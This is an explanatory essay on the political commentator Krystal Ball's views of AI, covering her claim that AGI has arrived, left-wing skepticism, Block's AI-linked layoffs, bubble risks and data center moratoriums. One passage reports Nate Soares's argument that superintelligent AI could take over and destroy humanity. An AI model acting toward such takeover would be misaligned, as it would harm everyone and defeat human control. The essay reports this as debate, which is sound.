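# Krystal Ball on AI, class and what workers should demand

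## Who Krystal Ball is and what she thinks AI can do

Krystal Ball (born 1981) is an American political commentator and a co-host of *Breaking Points*, a news show on YouTube and podcast platforms. She is a left populist who sides with ordinary working people against a wealthy elite and wants to redistribute money and power. She treats artificial intelligence mostly as a question of who owns it, who loses work to it and who decides how companies and governments use it. She has no known written program on AI, so her position has to come from her on-air remarks, which she often makes while arguing about something else.

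Ball grew up in King George County, Virginia, and has an economics degree from the University of Virginia. In 2010 she ran for Congress as the Democratic candidate in Virginia's 1st district and lost to the Republican incumbent, Rob Wittman, by about 64% to 35%. From 2012 to 2015 she co-hosted *The Cycle*, a talk show on the liberal cable channel MSNBC. In a 2014 monologue on the show, she urged Hillary Clinton not to run for president. Her 2017 book, *Reversing the Apocalypse*, argued that the Democratic Party should go back to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of the 1930s, and intervene far more in the economy. Summaries of that argument don't usually mention automation, so the book isn't firm evidence that she was thinking about its effect on jobs at the time.

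In 2018 she began hosting *Rising*, a webcast of the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. Saagar Enjeti, a right-leaning populist, joined her in 2019. The two wrote a book, *The Populist's Guide to 2020*, and left in 2021 to start *Breaking Points*, which now has about two million YouTube subscribers and gets most of its revenue from paid subscriptions.

The show normally pairs a host from the left with a host from the right. *Krystal Ball*, Joshua Citarella's introduction to his interview "Unabashed Left Populism", describes the aim as bringing American politics back into line with the popular will. Left and right populists share an enemy, roughly the corporate and political establishment, but disagree about much of the remedy. Ball supported Bernie Sanders for president in 2020, while Enjeti did not come to populism from the left. The hosts may therefore agree that an AI company is behaving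 badly but want different things done about it.

### Her claim that AGI has already arrived

Ball made her plainest statement about what AI can do on February 27, 2026, in Breaking Points' *2/27/26* (2026). The hosts were discussing why Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would defy the Pentagon while racing its competitors. Ball, who thought the race had become short, said, "I'm persuaded that we've already achieved artificial general intelligence," and complained that people kept moving the goalposts instead of admitting it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. She saw superintelligence as the next milestone and thought it would be just as hard to say when AI had reached it. She expected it soon, but hoped it would not come before the next presidential election.

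Superintelligence is a much bigger claim than AGI, which ordinarily means something like a competent colleague. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus cites the definition that the mathematician I. J. Good gave in 1965: a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

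Ball did not define AGI when she said it was here, and whether she was right depends heavily on the definition. Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (2025) describes AGI as technology that can match or beat human abilities on any number of tasks, and says its expected arrival date depends on whom you ask and what exactly they mean. Ball had a good case in February 2026 if AGI means one system that performs respectably across a very wide range of intellectual tasks, but a much weaker one if it means a system that could take over an office worker's whole job, including projects that last months and work that relies on half-remembered conversations.

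Her political argument depends on a weaker claim than either of these. Earlier in the same episode, she said there was "simply no doubt" that AI would cause significant disruption, given Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and for general office tasks, and she described those who still doubted it as in denial. She left open how fast the disruption would come, which fields it would hit, how long large organizations would need to work out how to use the tools, and whether they would fire people or just stop replacing those who leave. This position is more careful than "AGI is here" suggests by itself, and someone could accept nearly all of it while rejecting the AGI label.

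Quotations from the show need care because the available transcripts are machine-made and do not name the speakers, and the summaries published with them sometimes misattribute lines. The summary for February 27 attributes a remark about New York's mayor to Enjeti, although the people talking that day appear to be Ball, the journalist Ryan Grim and the producer Griffin Davis. Context shows that Ball made the AGI remark, because the speaker tells Ryan to go ahead, resumes the argument after him, and then addresses Griffin by name. Someone in the same conversation also says that AI might "nuke the planet" and that human extinction is a possibility older radicals never had to consider, but that could be Grim, so it is not reliable evidence of Ball's views.

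The same problem affects her best-known encounter with the idea of AI catastrophe. On September 25, 2025, she and Grim hosted Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast episode from the same day, present his argument that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes, and that the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop it. Breaking Points' *9/25/25* (2025) carries the line "AI takeover poses imminent danger", but that is how the show billed the segment. No remark of Ball's from the interview has turned up in print, so it is unclear whether she accepted all or part of Soares's conclusion or simply thought that viewers should hear it. Five months later she said that superintelligence comes next and may come fast. That fits with his fears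 but doesn't commit her to them, since she could expect superintelligence soon and worry mainly about who will own it.

### The left's argument over whether AI is real

Much of the American left thinks Ball is wrong about the technology. Their suspicion starts with AI companies' financial incentives. A company that can replace a large share of the world's paid labor is worth trillions, far more than one that sells a somewhat better search tool. Investors will pay the higher price only if they believe the company can replace that labor, so executives have every reason to say it can, whether or not it's true. On this view, a chief executive who warns of mass unemployment is promoting the company to investors.

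AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise that AGI will transform society is central to the companies' pitch for investment. The timing of Ball's own statement fits this pattern uncomfortably well. In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, from that same February, Gita Jackson quotes the technology writer Brian Merchant, who observed that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. Merchant argued that AI companies now also needed the hype to lift their stock ahead of public offerings planned for later in the year and to help them get federal money.

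People with a motive to sell AI may still be telling the truth about it, so the skeptics also need an argument about the technology itself. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, makes one in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. He argues that a language model only predicts, a small chunk of text at a time, what the user expects to hear. Because it can't tell true from false, he says, engineers will never remove its errors. He describes "agents", the systems that carry out multi-step tasks, as just language models linked together or connected to other software, and says they tend to amplify mistakes. Automation should raise output per worker, but he finds no such effect in the economy as a whole. He cites a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower, though they believed they were working faster.

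The linguist Emily Bender gives another argument against the idea of generality. Bender (2026) argues that the systems for protein folding, chess, translation and chat are separate, each built for its purpose. They look like one flexible learner, she argues, only because people call all of them "AI".

Scherer also worries that politicians who accept that a revolution is imminent end up debating policy on the industry's terms. His example is Sanders, who has warned of tens of millions of lost jobs. The concern applies to Ball too, who goes further than Sanders because she thinks AGI is already here.

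The best-known reply came from the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans in February 2026. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, he collects left-wing descriptions of AI as "spicy autocomplete" (the novelist Cory Doctorow) and as a "con" (Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna), and argues that they confuse how AI works with how much it matters. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, yet it warms the planet because the molecule absorbs infrared radiation. Likewise, "it only predicts the next word" sounds deflating because it leaves out what a system must have learned to predict well across millions of different cases. He adds that the description is out of date, because developers now also train models on which answers people prefer and on working through problems in steps.

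Kagan-Kans also points to a tension between the skeptics' claims that bosses are replacing employees with AI and that AI cannot do the job. This is less of a contradiction than he makes it sound, because a boss can fire people for a bad reason and get worse results. His more damaging example is from the left-wing magazine *n+1*, which wrote in fall 2025 that AI progress was already slowing and would stall. Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released weeks later.

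He grants that the skeptics have reasons for doubt. The technology industry spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency, and its leaders keep building AI while saying it might destroy the world. Jackson replied that a calculation done billions of times is still a calculation, and that the question leftists ask about AI is whether it improves their lives and livelihoods.

Ball asks Jackson's question, who benefits, but accepts something close to Kagan-Kans's estimate of the technology. Others on the left do the same. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, calls the instinct to dismiss AI a political liability, because nobody can argue persuasively for reining in a technology after conceding that it isn't important. A socialist piece published by Counterfire argues that underestimating AI leads to poor strategy, and that powerful AI strengthens the case for social ownership.

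In Breaking Points' *5/14/26* (2026), Ball said that she would play devil's advocate with Zach Exley, a former Sanders adviser who runs the think tank New Consensus and believes that AI will end most paid work. She said that many progressives see AI as a marketing gimmick, because the companies have to claim that they can replace workers to justify their valuations. She asked why he was confident that AI was more than a "glorified Google search". She added "I think you're right", which may refer to his forecast or only to his complaint, a few minutes earlier, that the left has trouble seeing what is coming. Either way, calling herself a devil's advocate implied that she didn't share the progressives' skepticism, and what she had said in February leaves little doubt about that.

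Exley answered mostly from experience. He said that one AI costing $100 a month could do the work of a ten-person software team and finish in days projects that would once have taken a year. He thought mundane problems held AI agents back, namely poor memories and little access to a user's keyboard and screen. His own agent could discuss any part of human history but could not press the submit button on a website or buy him a plane ticket. He expected engineers to fix this within a few years, after which an AI would join the team meeting and do anything its members could do.

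This evidence is one enthusiast's testimony, and nobody measured the ten-person team. It also fits poorly with Ball's claim. If agents could not reliably fill in a web form in May, the AGI she had announced in February was AGI only in the looser sense.

### Both views against the AI of late 2026

Evidence since then has counted against the marketing theory, at least as an account of what AI can do. Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can copy the answer to a question about next month from old text, and the outcome doesn't depend on a company's publicity. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as whether a party will win an election. A system that only told users what they expected to hear should not be able to forecast that well.

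The leading forecasters are specialized systems from startups, as Bender could fairly point out, but Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind and expects the general models to match top humans by the end of the year. People use these same models to write code and draft documents, which weakens the claim that their generality is an illusion. Scherer's 19% figure describes the programming tools of 2025, which have changed a great deal since. Even Merchant, one of the left's sharpest critics of AI, told the Carnegie Endowment that he would not call it useless and that its ability to write code is not much disputed.

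Ball's stronger wording needs some qualification. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI abilities that are excellent on some problems and fail surprisingly on others that look similar. People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, but it isn't safe to assume this of AI. Alexander's report has the same gap, because researchers don't yet know how far the forecasters' success extends to other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the odds of another. This matters to an employer who wants to hand over a whole job, including its unusual tasks.

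The skeptics' arguments about the economy are stronger than their arguments about what AI can do. A very capable model can still change employment slowly, because companies have to reorganize around it, check its work and decide whom they still need. Ball allowed for this in February, when she said that large organizations take a while to figure such things out.

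## Who gains when AI replaces workers

Ball's doubts about shared prosperity start with layoffs at Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App. On February 26, 2026, its CEO, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, he wrote that the company would go from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, because a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better. He thought most companies were late to realize this and would make similar cuts within a year. Block's shares rose nearly 18% the next day, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026).

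Ball discussed the news that morning on Breaking Points. She said she knew nothing about Block beyond what she had read on Twitter the day before. "The stock market loves when you lay off workers," she said, and she argued that other companies deciding what to do about AI would notice the reward. She had seen people argue that Dorsey hired too many staff during the pandemic and was now using AI as an excuse. She said he disputed this, but she thought it was close to irrelevant, because other executives would conclude either way that the market rewards mass layoffs.

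This is plausible, since top executives usually own a lot of their company's stock. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, who disagrees with Ball about how many jobs AI will destroy, describes the same incentive in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. She says companies often have several reasons for a layoff but credit AI in the press release because shareholders reward that explanation most. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that competition could also spread the cuts once a few companies had started. So even a layoff that AI only partly explains could lead other companies to cut jobs.

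The 18% jump in Block's share price is weaker evidence than Ball suggested. Dorsey's letter also reported that quarterly gross profit had risen 24%, and raised the forecast for 2026. Investors got all this news at once, so nobody can say how much of the jump was a response to the layoffs.

The layoffs were probably a large part of the good news, though. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports expected savings of $800 million to $900 million a year, or roughly $200,000 per job. In February Block forecast that adjusted operating income, a profit measure that excludes one-off costs such as severance, would rise by about $1.1 billion in 2026. A full year of savings would equal about three-quarters of that increase.

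### Was AI an excuse?

The over-hiring objection has a good deal of support. Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Fortune, 2024). Several rounds of cuts followed. When Block laid off 931 people in March 2025, Dorsey told staff he wasn't replacing them with AI, according to Benzinga's *Jack Dorsey Says Block Not 'Replacing Folks With AI'*. Less than three weeks before Block announced it was cutting nearly half its staff, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce could be cut through annual performance reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged.

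Ball also seems to have overstated Dorsey's denial. According to Angelo, Dorsey acknowledged that the layoffs were partly a reaction to hiring too many people during the pandemic. Angelo also cites a January report from Oxford Economics, which found that past over-hiring explained many of the layoffs that chief executives had blamed on AI.

Over-hiring probably isn't the whole explanation. Block had already shed thousands of people by February, and it then cut another 40% of its workforce while gross profit was growing quickly. Block's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to the company's live software in mid-April as in January. If the number of engineers also fell by 40%, total changes still rose by about half. Changes to code are a crude measure of useful work, but Block also reported that a smaller share of them caused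 problems.

*Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August that other businesses could copy the approach. His explanation has also shifted somewhat toward management. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he blamed a chain of command that slowed the flow of information, which is a reason to remove managers whether or not AI can do their work.

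### What happened at Block afterwards

Block's results would have encouraged anyone looking to the company as an example. It made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, but that included $852 million of restructuring and other charges. By the third quarter, adjusted operating income was up 92% from a year earlier, to $923 million. SmartArena's *Block* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.3% on November 4, the day after the results. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, so an executive who credited the layoffs might be mistaken.

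On that same day, Block told more employees that they were losing their jobs. In February, Dorsey had defended making one huge cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The new cuts covered customer and risk operations, among other areas, according to Baller Alert, which cited an internal notice seen by Business Insider. The notice mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not name AI, and Block hasn't disclosed the total number of cuts. These smaller cuts look more like the slow job loss that worries Ball most.

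In the February letter, Dorsey did promise to help people outside the company, writing that small businesses and consumers would feel the economic effects of the same shift and that "Our job is to help them through it." These people are Block's customers, though, and the help consists of Block's products. One is Borrow, a short-term Cash App loan that customers say they take out largely to stay flexible until their next paycheck. Borrowers may well find such loans useful, and many users of Afterpay, Block's installment-payment service, have comfortable incomes. But Block earns money from this help, and the promise gives neither its customers nor its former employees any share of what it saves on wages. The letter was more specific about shareholders, who had received more capital through larger share repurchases.

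### Surveillance or a casino

If other companies follow Block, the people they lay off will need another source of income. The panel on Breaking Points that February morning thought the Trump administration was offering two things in place of a safety net. One was a police state, with mass surveillance and a $1.5 trillion defense budget to keep people in line. The other was a "lotto casino economy" for people who no longer believe that hard work pays. They can bet on a parlay, a sports bet that pays only if every prediction in it comes true. They can trade on inside information at Polymarket, a site for betting on events, or buy a cryptocurrency and try to sell it before the price collapses. The speaker called all of this predatory and said the vast majority of people would lose heavily.

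It isn't certain that Ball was the speaker. The person who first contrasts left-wing ideas with "dystopian mass surveillance" had just agreed with Ball by name, so that person must be someone else. The longer passage about the casino is probably hers, because it fits what she almost certainly said in an exchange with Enjeti on Breaking Points in May, when she named AI and gambling as the economy's growth sectors and called them predatory and exploitative.

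The two futures exaggerate government policy. Nobody on the panel pointed to a plan to use surveillance or gambling to deal with job losses from AI. By June the administration was considering government stakes in AI companies, which fits neither future.

The panel's underlying worry, that AI is arriving in a country that already does little for people who lose out, has better support. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI would probably have done less harm in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and antitrust policy was robust. He thinks today's concentration of wealth, which he puts far above that of the late 19th-century Gilded Age, will make the damage worse.

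### A bubble and a real technology

Ball doesn't assume that AI companies themselves will get rich. In Breaking Points' *6/8/26* (2026), she said that AI "is both a bubble and it is going to be extraordinarily transformational", though she said she might change her mind. The summary published with the transcript attributes this line to her guest, the economics reporter Jeff Stein. But the speaker is replying to Stein, mentions her conversations with Exley, and then asks Enjeti whether he agrees, so it was almost certainly Ball.

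She compared AI with the internet, which changed the world even though the dot-com boom ended in a crash. Stein had just said that Microsoft's market value peaked at about 6% of US GDP in 1999 and then fell to 3%, though the company went on to great success, and that the value of Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, had come close to 20%.

Ball based her argument for a bubble on competition. She said that most startups were using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, because it was almost as good as the American ones and far cheaper. AI might therefore become something like a utility, cheap and available everywhere, which would transform the economy without making the American AI companies hugely profitable. In response, Enjeti pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in billions of dollars despite DeepSeek, and that one company had reportedly spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's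 models in a single month. This is a fair objection to the claim that buyers will choose the cheapest model, but large revenues might still not justify the companies' share prices.

If Ball is right about AI as a utility, cheap AI would leave less profit for OpenAI and more for the companies that use AI to cut their payrolls, or for their customers if competition forces prices down. Who gains would then depend more on who owns the employers and less on who owns the AI labs.

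A crash could hurt people who never chose to invest in AI. The hosts' example was SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI and was about to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.75 trillion. Morningstar, an investment research firm, thought it was worth less than half that. Nasdaq had agreed to add SpaceX to its index unusually quickly, while the S&P 500's managers had refused to. An index fund holds the companies in an index roughly in proportion to their market value, so it has to buy a new member whatever the price. The shares then end up in the 401(k) retirement accounts of people who thought they had picked something safe. If a company that makes up 4% of a fund loses half its value, the fund loses 2%.

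A loss of 2% is tolerable, but AI stocks tend to fall together. Early that June, chip companies lost more than $1.2 trillion of market value in one day. Rich households would lose the most money in a crash because they own the most stock, but other people could lose their jobs. The hosts said that spending on data centers had overtaken all public infrastructure spending in the country, so a sudden stop might cause a recession. Workers could then lose out first to AI that works and later to the collapse of the investment boom that paid for it.

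### Could the economy run on the rich?

Exley thinks that AI will eventually hurt the owners as well. In May he told Breaking Points that capitalism needs customers as an animal needs oxygen. In what he calls the demand doom loop, companies lay people off, those people spend less, and companies then sell less and lay off more people. Since World War II, governments have broken such loops by giving people money, and even without help, new industries eventually hired the workers that old ones had let go. Exley expects that new industries won't do so this time, because AI will be able to do the new jobs too. He compares workers to horses, which had no other work once engines could do everything they did. Ball didn't adopt Exley's theory on air that day.

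One of the hosts, whom the transcript doesn't identify, countered that so much consumer spending already comes from the wealthy that perhaps the economy no longer needs everyone else. Exley answered that the top 20% of the population do more than half of the spending, and that these are the first people AI will put out of work.

An example with made-up job losses shows how this would work. Suppose the country spends $100 in total, $50 of it by the top fifth, and a tenth of that group lose their jobs. If they are typical of the group, they had been spending $5. Cutting that by 40% would lower total spending by $2, or 2%, in the first round. The average person in the top fifth spends four times as much as the average person outside it, so it would take four times as many layoffs among everyone else to have the same effect. Block's savings of roughly $200,000 per job suggest that its layoffs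 hit the kind of people Exley has in mind.

Whether this becomes a doom loop depends on the size of the later rounds. If every dollar of lost spending leads to another 50 cents of cuts, the losses run 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, and add up to 4%. At 80 cents they add up to 10%, which would be a terrible recession but would still end. The total is 2% divided by (1 − *r*), where *r* is the further loss caused by each lost dollar, and it grows without limit only if *r* is 1 or more.

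Several things keep *r* down. Unemployment benefits replace some of the lost income, and the wages that a company saves go to shareholders, into lower prices, or into more AI and the data centers that run it, all of which can create demand. Exley's argument holds only if these effects are too small to make up for the lost wages. He has a point about shareholders, since rich people usually save more of an extra dollar than workers do.

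Exley's answer to the host is less convincing, because the top fifth includes both well-paid employees and people who live off what they own. AI can take away the employees' salaries, but it may make the owners richer. An economy that relied increasingly on the owners' spending would be very unequal, but it wouldn't necessarily collapse. Exley considered an extreme version, in which the rich retreat to New Zealand and build their own economy with AI. He called the idea absurd and said that it would no longer be capitalism, but what such an economy is called doesn't show that it couldn't work.

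### What the job figures show

The national data show no sign of the loop so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and roughly one in 800 American workers in total. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend, although they will last only as long as the construction does.

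Goldman's count could be too high or too low. It includes layoffs that companies blame on AI but would have made anyway, and it leaves out jobs that companies never advertise because existing staff now get more done. Figures discussed in Edwards's interview with Platformer suggest the second effect may be real. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in May that employment had fallen 0.2% in 18 occupations exposed to AI while rising 0.8% elsewhere. The Dallas Fed found that employment in the most exposed sectors had dropped about 1% since late 2022. Workers under 25 were hit hardest, mostly because employers weren't creating entry-level jobs.

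Edwards thinks AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, but she doesn't think these figures show much. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022, and the labor market peaked about three months later. Even without AI, employers in a weak market can demand more experience for the same job, which shuts out young people. She says this would explain almost everything happening to them.

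She also rejects the idea that AI will create a permanently unemployed class. She accepts that a company may need 20 people where it once needed 200, but says most of the other 180 will find work, since the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. She adds that the jobs exposed to AI employ too few of the country's 170 million workers for the worst scenarios to happen. She compares this to the pandemic, when 22.5 million people lost their jobs within weeks and the labor market recovered in about three years.

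This is a strong argument against expecting mass unemployment from AI's effects on the economy so far. It is weaker against Exley's forecast, which covers nearly every job done on a computer, not only those in technology companies. The pandemic comparison is also limited, because restaurants and hotels reopened and hired people for much the same work, whereas a company that has automated a job has no reason to bring it back. And the recovery Edwards describes depended on stimulus checks and expanded benefits to replace lost incomes, the kind of government help the February panel feared would not come.

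Edwards is closer to Ball on who gains. She says that corporate profits are at their highest in a century and that workers' share of national income has fallen to about its 1929 level. The gap between profits and workers' share could keep growing while unemployment stays at 4%, if people who lose good jobs to AI find worse ones and their former employers keep the savings.

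## How she wants Democrats and the left to respond

Ball expects the Trump administration to do nothing for displaced workers, so her strategy is mostly to gain time until it leaves office. On Breaking Points on February 27, 2026, the morning after the Block layoffs, she said the most important work for now was to slow AI down and resist data centers, the large computing sites it runs on, "because this administration is not going to do anything." The speaker was almost certainly Ball, because she went straight on to introduce the next story and later referred back to that introduction while addressing Grim by name. Later in the episode she said she hoped superintelligence wouldn't arrive before the next presidential election, because the left needed the time to develop a policy framework, which she called a very significant task.

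She said little about what the framework should contain. Another speaker, apparently Grim, raised Medicare for All and green jobs that morning just after agreeing with Ball by name, but he presented them as the easy part. In a longer passage, the speaker, probably Ball, calls for a new social contract and "small d democratic control over this technology", so that AI benefits people in general and not just "a few capitalists". The speaker doesn't specify who would exercise that control. It could be Congress, a regulator, voters in a local referendum or a company's own workers, and they would often reach different decisions.

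In May, Ball told Exley on Breaking Points that, outside his own work, people still hadn't put enough thought into what to do beyond disliking the oligarchs.

### Who speaks for the public?

In the same interview, Ball played a clip of the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson arguing with Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a $15 billion data center project in rural Utah. O'Leary said the three county commissioners' unanimous vote for the project meant the public had approved it. Carlson asked how hard it could be for O'Leary, Amazon and Google to win over three county commissioners. O'Leary had followed the normal procedure of representative government, but Carlson doubted that this means much when one side has billions of dollars. Anyone who wants democratic control of AI has to say whether approval by local elected officials is enough.

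The fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder case for Ball, because there the elected government demanded control. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon offered to promise not to use Claude for anything unlawful. On February 27, Ball explained why the company thought this was worthless. The government can legally collect many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI can now put them together. She thought this clearly violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, but the law had not caught up. A promise to obey the law would still allow the surveillance.

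She also noticed that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other. One was to use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to produce what national security requires, which would treat Claude as essential. The other was to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger and stop other military contractors from using it.

Griffin Davis asked whether Anthropic was just protecting its brand. Ball thought the refusal was hard to explain purely as a way to make money. The AI companies believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate, and a fight with the federal government would make it harder for Anthropic to get there. After Grim pointed out that Anthropic had recently dropped one of its main safety commitments, Ball said it was "kind of fair" for the company to see itself as the only one in the race with any principles.

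Her inference is reasonable, though a public refusal can also attract customers and engineers. In June, a speaker who was apparently Ball said on Breaking Points that Anthropic was not perfect but was "the most responsible on the safety front" and had been very successful. If Anthropic could act on its principles and still do so well, the refusal is weaker evidence of sacrifice than she thought in February.

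The Pentagon carried out its second threat later that day. PBS News Hour reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI took the contract within hours, according to The Artificial Intelligence Show, a podcast. Relations later improved, and another episode of the podcast covered Anthropic's "thaw with the White House".

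Ball's support for Anthropic makes sense only if democratic control means more than doing what an elected government wants and includes rights that no administration can override. The outcome also gives her a good reason not to rely on companies she respects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that morning that he too wanted to rule out domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons, and Ball wondered how he would draw the line differently. Whatever protection Americans got then depended on terms another private company negotiated.

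### Slow loss or a sudden shock

Ball fears slow job loss more than sudden mass layoffs because of how people would react. She thinks politicians will have little reason to act if AI displaces many workers, but no more than the country has lived through before. People will say that the skilled professionals made it, so everyone else should work harder or get another degree. If jobs disappear on an unprecedented scale, nobody can plausibly blame the unemployed, and they might form a coalition big enough to win a new social contract. She called this "kind of a horrible thing to say". The February passage that makes this argument is apparently hers, since it returns to the choice between one big cut and many small ones that she had described when introducing the Block story.

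A slow loss of jobs could be hard to see. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million American jobs over ten years. That is about 83,000 a month, and employers lay off or fire about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Layoffs would rise by about 5%, and most of the people laid off would have no way of knowing whether they were part of the increase. If the same 10 million jobs went in three months, layoffs would roughly triple.

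The pandemic supports her argument up to a point. Congress approved relief checks and larger unemployment benefits within weeks, and hardly anyone blamed waiters for losing their jobs. But most of that help had expired by the end of 2021, and no lasting new social contract followed. The financial crisis of 2008 is worse for her argument, because it was also sudden and enormous, and people still found someone to blame. In February 2009 the CNBC commentator Rick Santelli complained on air about having to subsidize "the losers' mortgages", which helped launch the Tea Party movement. A shock makes people want something done, but they may well blame different people than Ball does.

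Waiting for a shock may also mean waiting a long time. In May, when Ball described how many Americans had fallen behind on their credit cards, Enjeti replied that people often imagine another 2008, when everything breaks at once. He thought life was instead just getting more expensive every year. He was talking about prices, but AI could take jobs gradually too.

Her argument is also in tension with her advice to slow AI down, since slower AI probably means slower job losses, the outcome she fears most. Someone on the panel joked that they were all accelerationists now, meaning people who want to hasten a crisis in the hope that something better follows. The two positions are compatible if the left uses the delay to win protections before the losses come. Without a framework ready, delay could simply make sudden job losses gradual.

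### Data centers as the "pressure point"

Ball told Exley that people had drawn a line at data centers because "it is the pressure point they have." A data center needs land, permits, water and a lot of electricity, and local governments have a say over some of these, while nobody gets to vote on whether a company releases a new model or lays off its staff. Breaking Points was already covering data centers' effect on electricity bills in September 2025, in the same episode as the Soares interview.

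Exley agreed that people should fight data centers wherever they could. He compared the protesters to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed the machines that were replacing them, and meant it kindly. But he said the fights were "not a solution to the whole problem of AI" and could become a distraction from the loss of nearly all office work. He argued that even if protesters stopped every data center, people would be able to run very good AI on their phones within a few years.

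That last point is weaker than it sounds, because running a finished model on a phone takes far less computing than training a new one or running thousands of agents to do a large company's work. A shortage of data centers could still slow AI down, but only if it were widespread, since a developer who loses a vote in one county can try the next.

Opposition to data centers has become widespread. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums on them and 12 states were working on statewide ones, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a national Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community.

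This opposition to data centers counts against Ball's view that people need a shock before they will act. It grew while unemployment was still fairly low, and much of it was a reaction to higher bills and to the centers' use of electricity and water. A gradual harm can evidently mobilize people if they can see where it comes from and have a way to stop it. When layoffs are spread thinly across thousands of offices, people can't see the source and have no way to stop them.

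It's less clear that the opposition can be turned into a movement about work. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a February poll that gave people random pairs of concerns about data centers and asked which worried them more. They picked utility costs 64% of the time and energy consumption 59% of the time. Politicians could address much of this without slowing AI. Axios reports that two possible presidential candidates, Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker, support a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. Even if that measure stopped families' electric bills from rising, workers could still lose their jobs to AI.

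### The moratorium and its critics

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to turn the local fights into a national moratorium. Their bill, announced in March 2026, would immediately ban new AI data centers until Congress put three kinds of safeguards in place, according to Sanders's office. AI would have to be safe and effective, workers would have to share in the economic gains, and data centers could not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

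The bill is close to what Ball had asked for a month earlier, although no statement of hers on it has turned up. Its main attraction is that it would give the companies a strong reason to accept rules. At present they can keep building if Congress does nothing, whereas under the bill they couldn't build until Congress acted. But the same Congress would have to pass the moratorium first, and Sanders says in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that the AI industry has already spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. The condition about workers is also vague enough that people could argue for years over whether Congress had met it.

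The usual objection is that China would pull ahead. Liccardo (2026) argues in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that no amount of regulation will stop AI and that slowing down will let China write the rules for the next century. O'Leary made a similar case to Carlson, saying that America should build the computing power first and then use its laws to keep that power in check. When the hosts discussed O'Leary on Breaking Points' *5/15/26* (2026), one of them called the China scare out of date because Trump had just been in Beijing praising Xi Jinping. But China could pull ahead even if the two presidents are on good terms. The bill's export ban would slow countries that depend on American chips, but it wouldn't stop China from building data centers with its own chips.

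Supporters of data centers also promise tax revenue and construction jobs, which matter to some of the unions that a labor-friendly left would want on its side.

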